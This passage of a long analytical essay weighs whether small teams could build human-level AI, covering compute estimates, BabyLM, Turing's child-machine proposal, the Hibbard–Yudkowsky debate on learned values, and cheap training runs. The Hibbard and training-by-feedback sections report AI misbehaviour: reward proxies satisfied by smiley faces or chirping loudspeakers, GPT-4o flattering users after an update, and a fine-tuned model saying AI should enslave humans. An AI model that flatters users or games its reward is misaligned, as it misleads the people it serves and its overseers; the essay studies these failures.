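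Byrnes mainly answers Christiano by pointing to the cortex, which he considers a learning algorithm that works and that nobody understands. He thinks large language models (LLMs) lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and make up for it with huge amounts of computing and engineering. He expects somebody to eventually find a design that has this core, probably in 5 to 25 years. He guesses that human-level AI at human speed would then need "something like one consumer gaming GPU", both to run and to train from scratch. He doesn't defend this guess in the essay, but says it is based largely on his opinions about what computations the brain performs.

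Byrnes also says that the new design would need 1,000 times less training compute than the LLMs of 2022. If the comparison is with GPT-4, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 ten years at 30% of its top 16-bit speed. Byrnes thinks one gaming card might take "many months", so he must have in mind a method that needs even less compute or works with less precise numbers. He expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, which would finish in about eleven weeks. Both projects would be small, but the one-card version would need a more efficient algorithm.

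Byrnes guesses that once the design did anything impressive, it would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecasting scenario based on LLMs, assumes millions of person-years to cover a similar gap. Byrnes also expects the number of groups able to train such a system to reach the tens of thousands once the method is known.

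### Would a large cluster get there first?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that a much better design may exist, but he expects a weaker, less efficient version to come first, which someone with a large cluster could run. He thinks AI running on that cluster would be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence.

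If the early version needs 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime, it needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which only the largest companies could supply. A small team could still have the idea first, but it would have to cut the computing required by a factor of 1,000 before a company noticed the idea. This is a strong reply if researchers publish as they go, and Byrnes himself expects the new design to come from people who post their papers and code online. It is weaker if the team keeps its work secret, or if the early results look too poor to interest a company.

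Byrnes compares the new design to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and then very little to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimated from the training curves for Go that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman took 30 to 300 times more computation. A company might easily manage a 30-fold increase, but a team already using all of its few dozen chips could not. He adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet researchers still needed many years to develop one.

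Another commenter argues that evolution can only keep changes that are immediately useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts, perhaps twenty. A team that had found five of them should then already have some results. Someone else replied that engineers improved the steam engine one step at a time, but a person who copies a finished engine piece by piece may get no movement until the last piece is in place. Byrnes thinks the partial versions would be less impressive than existing LLMs, so few people would pay attention. He may be right that the world would get little warning, but a small team would still have to find all twenty parts.

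Greenblatt also estimated about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger and better-funded group creates powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back, for instance because of government rules. He said his real forecast would be slightly higher, out of respect for people who disagree with him.

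The chance that a small project will ever build human-level AI must be higher than 3%, and could be much higher, because the 3% estimate leaves out a small team that takes a year, one that stops at human level, and one that succeeds after a company has shown the way. The two-week limit is also very demanding. At 30% of their top speed, 32 H100s do about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in two weeks, or 4% of the lifetime estimate. Either most of the learning would have to happen earlier and look unimpressive, or the system would have to learn with far less computation than a person.

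### What past discoveries cost

Past advances offer some evidence about what small teams can do. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the SIAI. For each improvement, he worked out from the original paper the total computing used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

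Many of the improvements took little computing to develop. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and its inventors trained each model on a single machine with eight chips. An RTX 5090 could repeat those experiments in about a week. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though two of the nine needed more than 1,000 chips for brief tests. Barnett calculated that about half of the improvements would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, or more total computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

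So a small project can often run the experiments behind an important idea, but it is less clear that it would have the idea. Companies produced 29 of the 36 improvements and universities the other seven. The published computing totals leave out failed experiments and the earlier work that each paper built on. The computing power used to develop a typical new improvement is also growing about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues, the median improvement in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Some of this growth may come from researchers using chips just because they have them, and Barnett thinks they would find ways to use less computing power under a cap.

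A discovery made with little computing power can also be of little use without a large computer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations from that period in small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the research group's summary, attributes most of the rest to innovations whose benefits grow with the amount of computing power used. The main example is the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with model size. Its inventors could discover it on eight chips, but only organisations with thousands of chips got the full benefit.

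Those results are about methods that companies chose for very large models. A design that worked best on one gaming card could hardly have made it onto Barnett's list, so its absence is little evidence against such a design. Byrnes sees some support for his own view in the work of Gundlach and colleagues. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer add up to less than a factor of 10. If researchers find most of the gains soon after the main idea appears, the next big idea might also mature quickly and with little labour. He calls this weak evidence, which seems right for a single case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise treats these results as a weak reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from past algorithmic progress.

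### Carmack and other independent builders

John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, is probably the best-known person to try building AGI with a small team. He raised $20 million for his company, Keen Technologies, in 2022, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, joined him the following year. Carmack told the news site Dallas Innovates in 2023 that the code for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, which one person could write. He thought only a few important ideas were missing.

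In May 2025, at the Upper Bound conference in Canada, John Carmack showed a robot that plays a real Atari console. It watches the screen through a camera, moves the joystick with motors, and learns as it plays. He also said that such systems still forget old games when they learn new ones, and that practice at several games doesn't make them much quicker to learn the next. Children easily remember old games and use what they learned to pick up new ones, and a compact general learning algorithm should too. Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, has not announced anything close to human-level AI since.

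Older small projects have done no better. Goertzel's Novamente, which Hibbard imagined reaching human level on 10^11 operations per second, never did, and neither did OpenCog, the open-source project that grew out of it. The SIAI gave up trying to build an AI and now campaigns for a halt to such work. These failures should lower our confidence that the missing ideas are easy to find. But they are weak evidence about the next twenty years, because only a few teams have made a serious attempt and Byrnes never claimed that most attempts would succeed.

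### What language models have changed

The success of LLMs is modest evidence against the idea that AI would stay unimportant until a small group suddenly brought it to human level. In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt says that Yudkowsky expected no large economic effects from AI before then. Companies have instead invested enormous sums in systems that fall short of human level, as people who expected gradual progress had predicted. Greenblatt treats this as evidence of about 2 to 1 against sudden progress. Someone who had thought sudden and gradual progress equally likely would now give sudden progress a probability of one third.

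Hanson was largely right about the importance of hardware and content. LLMs use vastly more computing power than earlier systems and learn from an enormous amount of human writing. He was less accurate about how systems would acquire that content. His examples were CYC, with its carefully built store of knowledge, and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which combined many small contributions. An LLM instead uses one general learning method to learn law, programming and French from the same body of text. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected from a good architecture, although it needed the computing power of a data centre.

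Byrnes's forecast depends on his 2025 prediction that LLMs would never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whatever developers added to them. The models have improved a great deal since then, so the prediction now looks less safe. If he is wrong, large companies will probably reach human-level AI first. A design that needs less computing power could still exist, and a small team could find it later.

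The best remaining reason to think such a design is possible is that children learn from so few words. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens and learned less from them. A much better way of learning from data is therefore possible, but it may not need less computing power. If the lifetime estimate is about right, a child's brain does around 3 × 10^15 FLOP for every word the child hears, about 3,000 times what GPT-3 used per token. Much of that computation supports seeing, moving and other activities, and nobody knows how much of it a machine could leave out.

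## Teaching a simple machine as a child is taught

If a child can learn so much from so few words, a programmer might do better to write a child's mind and educate it than to write an adult's. Turing (1950) came to this idea after working out how long the adult version would take. He thought a machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation, which is half the size he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate about sixty people could finish the job in fifty years, if they never threw anything away. (They couldn't take weekends off either: 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10^9.)

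He proposed splitting the job into writing a child program and educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. He assumed educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Teaching would then replace most of 3,000 person-years of programming with perhaps twenty years of school. The education would have to succeed only once, because the machine's owner could then copy it.

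Turing didn't expect anyone to write a good child program at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution, but hoped it would go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. Repeated teaching uses up some of the labour saved by starting with a simple program. If it takes ten years of lessons to find out whether a child program is any good, a small team will test very few of them.

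### What the pupil needs

Such a machine needs a way to learn from lessons, a source of experience, and feedback on its performance. Turing saw that rewards and punishments alone would be very slow feedback, because the pupil would get at most one binary digit of information from each. At one a second, conveying 10^9 binary digits would take more than thirty years without a break. So the teacher also needs an "unemotional" channel, such as a language for giving instructions. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that a pupil can learn without some senses as long as pupil and teacher can communicate in both directions.

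He had tried this with a simple child machine. He taught it a few things, but thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Later attempts gave the machine a body. In 1993 Rodney Brooks's group at MIT began building Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms. They hoped it would develop as an infant does, by handling objects and interacting with people. Cog learned to coordinate some of its movements, but it was still far short of a toddler's abilities when the project ended in 2003.

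Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj proposed an "AGI preschool" in 2009. The machine would control a body in a virtual nursery school, where teachers would give it typical preschool tasks, such as building with blocks. Goertzel's team had already taught virtual dogs some tricks by demonstrating them and rewarding good attempts. No machine has progressed from the preschool to work at roughly primary-school level.

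Both projects could supply experience and feedback, so the learner was probably the weak part. But neither project produced a measurement that another team could use to determine how far the project had fallen short.

### BabyLM

Language researchers now have such a measurement in BabyLM, an annual competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on no more words than a child hears. The main track, Strict, allows 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Strict-Small allows 10 million. Competitors can make at most ten passes over the text, since no child hears the same conversation hundreds of times.

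In the 2025 round, the standard 100-million-word collection contained 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. The rest was adult conversation. An amateur can afford to take part. One of the organisers' reference models for Strict has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens in ten passes through the collection. By the formula given earlier, that training takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or five hours on one RTX 5090 gaming card.

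Frontier models are trained on far more text than a child hears. The organisers compare the 13-year-old with Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion words, over 10,000 for every word the child had heard. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or 360,000 for each of the child's words.

The best-documented round, in 2025, drew 32 models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most popular approach was curriculum learning, which presents training material in a planned order, often from easy to hard. This is the closest thing in the competition to a school syllabus, but the best results came from changing the model's design or its training task. One winning model's training concentrated on the words it predicted least accurately.

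The 2025 round also let a larger model act as a teacher. In the winning entry, the pupil continued a story, the teacher marked its attempt for coherence, readability and creativity, and the pupil learned from the marks. It scored 37.6 on the combined tests. The organisers' own models give a better idea of what teaching added. The older GPT-2 Small scored 36.2 when it only read text and 37.3 when a teacher corrected its writing. The newer GPT-BERT scored up to 43.5 from reading alone. So the corrections added about one point and the better design about seven. The training schedules differed, so these figures are rough, but they don't suggest that good teaching can make up for a learner's simplicity. The teacher had also been trained on some 15 trillion tokens itself.

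Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their group had the best overall score in Strict-Small in the 2026 round, as of 8 September. They scored 42.25, and the next best group scored 41.80. These scores come from the public table on that date, not the final awards. The overall score averages nine measures, including how well the model predicts human reading times, so 42.25 doesn't mean that the model understood 42% of what it was tested on.

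The separate tests are easier to interpret. Among the ten leading models that Yang and colleagues compared, scores for choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair ran from 67 to 73, where guessing would give 50. Scores for physical common sense ran from 36 to 41, where guessing would give 37.5. Scores for keeping track of objects as people move them ran from 17 to 29, where guessing would give 20 because the 2025 version of that test offered five possible answers. A model can therefore learn a fair amount of grammar from 10 million words and still know almost nothing about what happens to objects when people move them.

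Yang and colleagues illustrate part of the problem with a passage in which someone moves a key from a drawer to a box, followed later by a question about where the key is. A model trained on text where "key" often appears near "drawer" can do well on most text without learning to follow the move. Their best model got extra training in which more of the nearby clues were missing, so it had to use information from further back. They credit an AI research system, Qiushi Engine, with running the whole project.

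On Strict, which allows more text, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026) placed sixth out of 55 with a design that handles relations between words separately from the words themselves. They point out that seven-month-old infants can pick up a pattern such as ABA from a few examples and recognise it in new syllables, which is hard for ordinary transformers. In their experiments, the design again mattered more than the training task.

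*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that was in first place in the new multilingual track when it was submitted. Edman and Fraser had a large language model summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. They also note that earlier competitors found that some of the child-like data, such as speech to children, lowered scores on standard tests. The best training text for models in this competition may be text written by a model trained on far more text. This helps anyone who can download such a model, but it hardly supports the idea of starting from a simple program and a child's experience.

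BabyLM supports one part of Turing's idea. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude from the first round that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's. In the 2025 round, some small models nearly matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar but remained well below people on tests of understanding. A separate study in that round found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

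A more serious problem for the teaching plan is that these models are poor at being taught. Large language models can pick up a new task from instructions or examples in the user's message. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing some fine-tuning tests with prompts that contained no worked examples, but concluded that the small models had seen too little text to develop a robust ability to learn from a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A child who has heard a hundredth of that much language can learn a new game by being shown how to play.

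A child gets much more than words. It sees, touches and moves things, and it wants things from the people who talk to it. That's a fair objection to treating BabyLM as a test of Turing's whole proposal, but adding pictures hasn't closed the gap so far. The 2025 track for text and images had one entry, which scored 19.9 overall, against 31.1 for the better of the organisers' two reference models.

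### Teaching it to want the right things

Turing warned that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it. This is a much more serious problem when teaching the machine values than when teaching it grammar.

Hibbard still thought teaching was the right way to give a machine its values. The happiness goal in his 2003 draft rule came from his 2001 proposal. In that proposal, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness from facial expressions and other signs, and designers would then build this learning into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion. These machines would get a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were unhappy, and would feel "unconditional love for all humans".

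In 2003 Hibbard compared the machine to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth, milk, touch and smiles. As the baby learns more about her, these simple values grow into rich feelings about her as a particular person. A machine that started with simple measures of happiness would likewise develop a model of what makes people happy in the long run, and its values could change as human values changed. Its teachers would have to be well-adjusted people, monitored by the public and screened like those who control major weapons.

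Screening would keep out teachers who wanted to teach the wrong thing, but Yudkowsky objects that a machine can still learn the wrong thing from an excellent teacher who gives all the right examples.

### Three smiles and a dozen other things

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. He replaced the tiny mannequins of his 2003 example with microscopic smiley faces, and asked whether a powerful machine built this way would fill the galaxy with them. The chapter also told the story of an army neural network that seemed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because the pictures with tanks had a different sky. The story may well be a legend, but the mistake is common in machine learning.

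Yudkowsky then gave a small worked example, which Hibbard (2006) reproduced in his reply of 15 June. The teacher shows the machine three human smiles, labelled as good, and twelve other things, labelled as bad. Later, when the machine is far more capable, it comes across eighteen new things. The table adds two simple rules the machine might have learned.

| Items | Teacher's label | Rule A: a person is smiling | Rule B: it has the shape of a smile |
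|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles | good | good | good |
| 6 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 1 car | bad | bad | bad |
| 2 new human smiles | none | good | good |
| 13 new dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and tiny factories | none | bad | bad |
| 3 tiny smiley faces | none | bad | good |

Both rules get all fifteen lessons right, so no test on those lessons can distinguish them. They also give the same answer on fifteen of the eighteen new items and differ only on the smiley faces. A machine that follows Rule B and can make trillions of smiley faces will do so.

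Including some smiley faces in the lessons and labeling them as bad would fix this example, but the teacher has to think of it beforehand. As Yudkowsky (2006) explained, a young machine can't fill the galaxy with anything, so nobody will correct it for doing so. By the time it can, a few people's frowns will count for very little against so many smiles.

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard complained that the example was absurd because it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could easily distinguish them, but argued that seeing a difference between two things doesn't determine which to count as good. For example, a superintelligent tank detector could describe tanks in detail and still sort pictures by the weather.

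Hibbard's better answer was human consensus. People constantly rely on agreement about what words mean, and almost everyone agrees that a microscopic smiley face isn't a human being. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already changed his design in this way in 2004. One part of the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement. Another part would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness that the first part recognised. He now rejected his older plan to make the machine's idea of happiness permanent.

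This is an improvement because people can keep correcting the machine when it meets something new. Yudkowsky replied that it moved the problem to defining "agreement". Tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy the first part, just as smiley faces had satisfied the old design. Hibbard's plan is also circular, because the machine counts agreement only from those it currently recognises as people. A mistake about who is a person therefore also changes who can correct it.

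Hibbard listed further conditions to prevent other bad outcomes. The machine should give dead people the worst possible happiness score, so that killing unhappy people wouldn't improve its results. It should average happiness across people, so that it couldn't improve its results just by creating more people. These are sensible precautions, but each one prevents only a problem he had foreseen. He didn't claim a proof, and said that "more likely" to be friendly was about as good as anyone could get.

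### Training by human feedback

Companies now train chatbots in a way that looks a lot like the 2004 design. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the chatbot gets a reward for answers that the second model rates highly.

Hibbard was right that a capable machine would learn the human consensus. Any good chatbot can explain why a smiley face is not a happy person, and it learned this mostly from human writing, before any training with rewards. But the reward may still favour something else. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began flattering users and encouraging bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This is a mild version of the chirping loudspeakers, in which users really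 did approve while the model got worse.

An experiment from the same year comes even closer to Yudkowsky's table, although it used fine-tuning on examples instead of human feedback. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which it gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had learned something about what sort of assistant gives such answers, and what it learned depended on the user's request as well as the code.

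Hibbard's faith in continued correction also has some support. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that retraining on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of this damage. But they knew the model had gone wrong and could still retrain it. OpenAI caught the flattery within days because a huge number of users complained about it. A small project that taught its machine in private would have to notice the problem on its own.

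## What small groups can train from scratch, and how fast the cost falls

The BabyLM contest keeps its models small by limiting how much text they are trained on. Outside the contest, anyone can download trillions of words of web text for free, so the main limit is how much computing they can pay for.

### Reproducing GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led the AI team at Tesla, publishes teaching code that lets one person train a chatbot from scratch. His project *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) covers every stage, from splitting text into tokens to a web page for talking to the finished model. The user picks the number of layers and the code works out the other settings, which reduces the skill a beginner needs as well as the cost.

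The usual goal is to match GPT-2. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says OpenAI trained the model in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip. The $73 run mentioned earlier was Karpathy's, in January 2026. In March, switching to a better text dataset cut the time on eight H100s from 2.76 hours to 2.02 and the cost to about $48. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's files, lists a 1.65-hour run ten days later, which would cost about $40.

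Matching GPT-2 means reaching its CORE score, an average over 22 tests on a scale where guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 1. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and the $48 model scored 0.2571. This is a low standard, and Karpathy says talking to the model is like talking to a kindergartener. In October 2025 he trained a larger version for about 33 hours on a $1,000 budget. It scored about 0.31 on CORE and, after further training, solved about 20% of a set of primary-school maths problems.

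People can also do this at home, with worse results. *nanochat d24 base champion* was trained on one RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card, and got a CORE score of 0.1514. A full GPT-2-grade run takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which an RTX 5090 could do in about a week.

Keller Jordan runs a public speed contest with an even smaller target. He was an independent researcher when he started it. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters, until its loss on new web text falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens.

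The training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 81.2 seconds in May 2026. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes setting the 81.2-second record with two classmates for a course at Yale. They tried dozens of ideas that failed before finding one that saved 0.6 seconds. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of that length costs about 54 cents.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analyzed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. That speedup is roughly the product of three factors: 6.7 from ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 from ideas that contestants adapted, and 1.6 from ideas they invented. So the contestants were mostly catching up with other people's research. They could gain this much in 22 months because the starting code was much like a 2019 model, and they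 had several years of published improvements to add.

One of the earliest records introduced Muon, a rule for adjusting the parameters during training, which the developers of the very large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. About a third of the records after January 2025 also involved a new idea.

Further progress isn't cheap. In July 2026 METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400, though it considers this very uncertain. At that rate a 31-fold speedup would cost a little over $800,000 in labour, although the early gains were surely easier. AI agents also need a lot of computing time to find such improvements. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks and about 14,000 hours of H200 time on another track of the contest. The better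 one cut training steps from 2,990 to 2,930.

### A seven-million-parameter puzzle solver

Matching GPT-2 is weak evidence that a small project can compete with the best models. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is stronger evidence because it competed with them on one type of problem.

The problem was ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, such as filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, but language models did badly on them for years.

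*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents TRM, a model with only two layers and 7 million parameters. TRM uses the same two layers repeatedly, whereas a large model passes its input through many different layers. It keeps a current answer and a scratchpad of numbers. In each cycle, it updates the scratchpad several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, which gives it a chance to fix earlier mistakes (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

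TRM scored 45% on the first ARC set and 8% on the harder second one. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that it beat most language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. The TRM paper won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC contest. Training takes about three days on four H100s, according to the instructions with the code, and would cost about $860 at $3 per chip-hour. Jolicoeur-Martineau works for Samsung, but a hobbyist could afford the same training run.

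This is good evidence that a clever design can make up for a model's very small size on a narrow task with exact rules. TRM can't hold a conversation, read instructions or write a program. It has to be trained on the kind of puzzle it will solve, and its other successes were with Sudoku and mazes. Its lead over the large models was also brief. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported a verified score of 97.5% for that language model on the first set.

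### Pooling computers over the internet

Individuals who can't afford a data centre might combine their machines, but chips training one model normally have to share their adjustments to the parameters after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that means sending about 20 gigabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second home connection would take 160 seconds per step, and a training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

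The start-up Prime Intellect got around this in 2024 when it trained INTELLECT-1. Each site trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps before sharing anything, and then sent a compressed summary of how its parameters had changed. This reduced the traffic about 400-fold. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days, with up to 14 sites working at once. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives its training compute:

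6 × 10^10 parameters × 10^12 tokens = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%.

The volunteers in these networks contributed data-center GPUs rather than laptops. Each INTELLECT-1 site had eight H100s, and at its largest the run used 112. That is more than a small project has, even if no large institution was in charge.

Later runs were more ambitious. In May 2025 Nous Research, another start-up, announced a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience, which it planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B* (2026) described a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Its developers called it the largest run of its kind so far. If they were right, Nous had completed less than a tenth of its planned training by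 then.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the computing behind such networks had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier models. The Covenant run used roughly a thousandth of the computing of the largest models with published estimates. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five years. But it is much easier to grow 20-fold from almost nothing than from thousands of expensive chips. Epoch considered further growth technically feasible but noted that reaching the frontier would take an astounding amount of hardware.

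Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached about 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second during the first months of the Covid pandemic, more than any supercomputer at the time. If all those machines had trained one model for a year without losing any time to communication, they would have done about 7.6 × 10^25 operations. That is only 15% of the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

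### How far a small project is from the frontier

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. Suppose a small project rents eight H100s for 30 days and gets 40% of their top 16-bit speed, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip:

8 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP

At $3 per chip-hour this costs about $17,000. It is also about a thirty-seventh of the middle estimate for a human lifetime.

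The project could spend its 8 × 10^21 FLOP training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 165 billion tokens, close to the common recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, which is the same size, on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 90 times as much computing. Even a model small enough to run on a gaming card can therefore be far too expensive for a small project to train well.

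The largest published estimate of training compute for any model is Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies rarely reveal enough for an estimate, and newer models may well have used more. The table includes TinyLlama, which four researchers in Singapore trained on 16 A100 chips (the generation before the H100) in about three months. It scored close to chance on MMLU.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
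|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nanochat* at GPT-2 level | not listed | not listed | 4 × 10^19 | 12 million |
| Eight H100s for 30 days | 8 billion | 165 billion | 8 × 10^21 | 60,000 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | 25,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| Grok 4 | unpublished | unpublished | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

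Using the eight chips for a year instead of a month would reduce the gap from 60,000 to about 5,000. Using 36 chips for a year would reduce it to about 1,100, so a small project would still need methods about a thousand times more efficient.

### How long better methods would take to close it

If methods become *g* times more efficient every year, a project with the same eight chips and 30 days can reach a fixed target after log(60,000) ÷ log(*g*) years. The three best-known estimates of *g* are roughly 3, 6 and 60.

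The last column also assumes that the project replaces its chips and gets 1.4 times as much computing for its money each year. The first two rows come from the GPT-2 speed contest.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Years with the same chips | Years with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed contest, same text | 1.6 | 23 | 14 |
| Speed contest, with better text | 2.2 | 14 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 10 | 7.7 |
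| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| MIRI researcher, December 2025 | 60 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The answer depends so heavily on the estimate that it's worth knowing what each one measured.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere made the lowest of the three estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected over 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on predicting the next word in a few standard collections of text. They fitted a formula relating each model's loss to its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its year of publication. They found that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which puts the annual gain between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

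Loss on old collections of text doesn't capture everything people now want from a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues instead combined scores from many tests into a single scale of ability, which let them compare models that had no tests in common. Using models from different dates, they estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given point on the scale fell by a factor of around 6 each year.

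The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an informal analysis that Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted in December 2025. He took a level of ability that some model had already reached and looked at how little computing later models needed to reach it. Tracking the model that needed the least computing at each level shows a steeper fall in the computing required than comparing typical models does.

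This is closer to a small project's situation, because such a project would also be catching up. But there are good reasons not to rely on the figure of 60. A developer can distil a small model from a much larger one, and the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. The small model then looks very efficient, but nobody could have built it from scratch with so little compute. Developers may also choose training data that resembles the tests. And the analysis covers only a few recent years, when developers were learning to get far more out of models after pre-training. Some of that is real progress that a small project could copy, but a few exceptional years aren't enough to forecast the next ten.

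The speed contest has the opposite problem, because it holds so much fixed. Everyone trains a model of the same small size on the same text, so nobody can cheat by distilling or changing the data. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, by a co-author of the *Origin* paper discussed earlier, compares the contest's results with the original GPT-2 and estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026. Including improvements in the choice and use of data raises this to about 2.2. Karpathy, as quoted by Willison, says the cost of training GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year, but that figure reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods.

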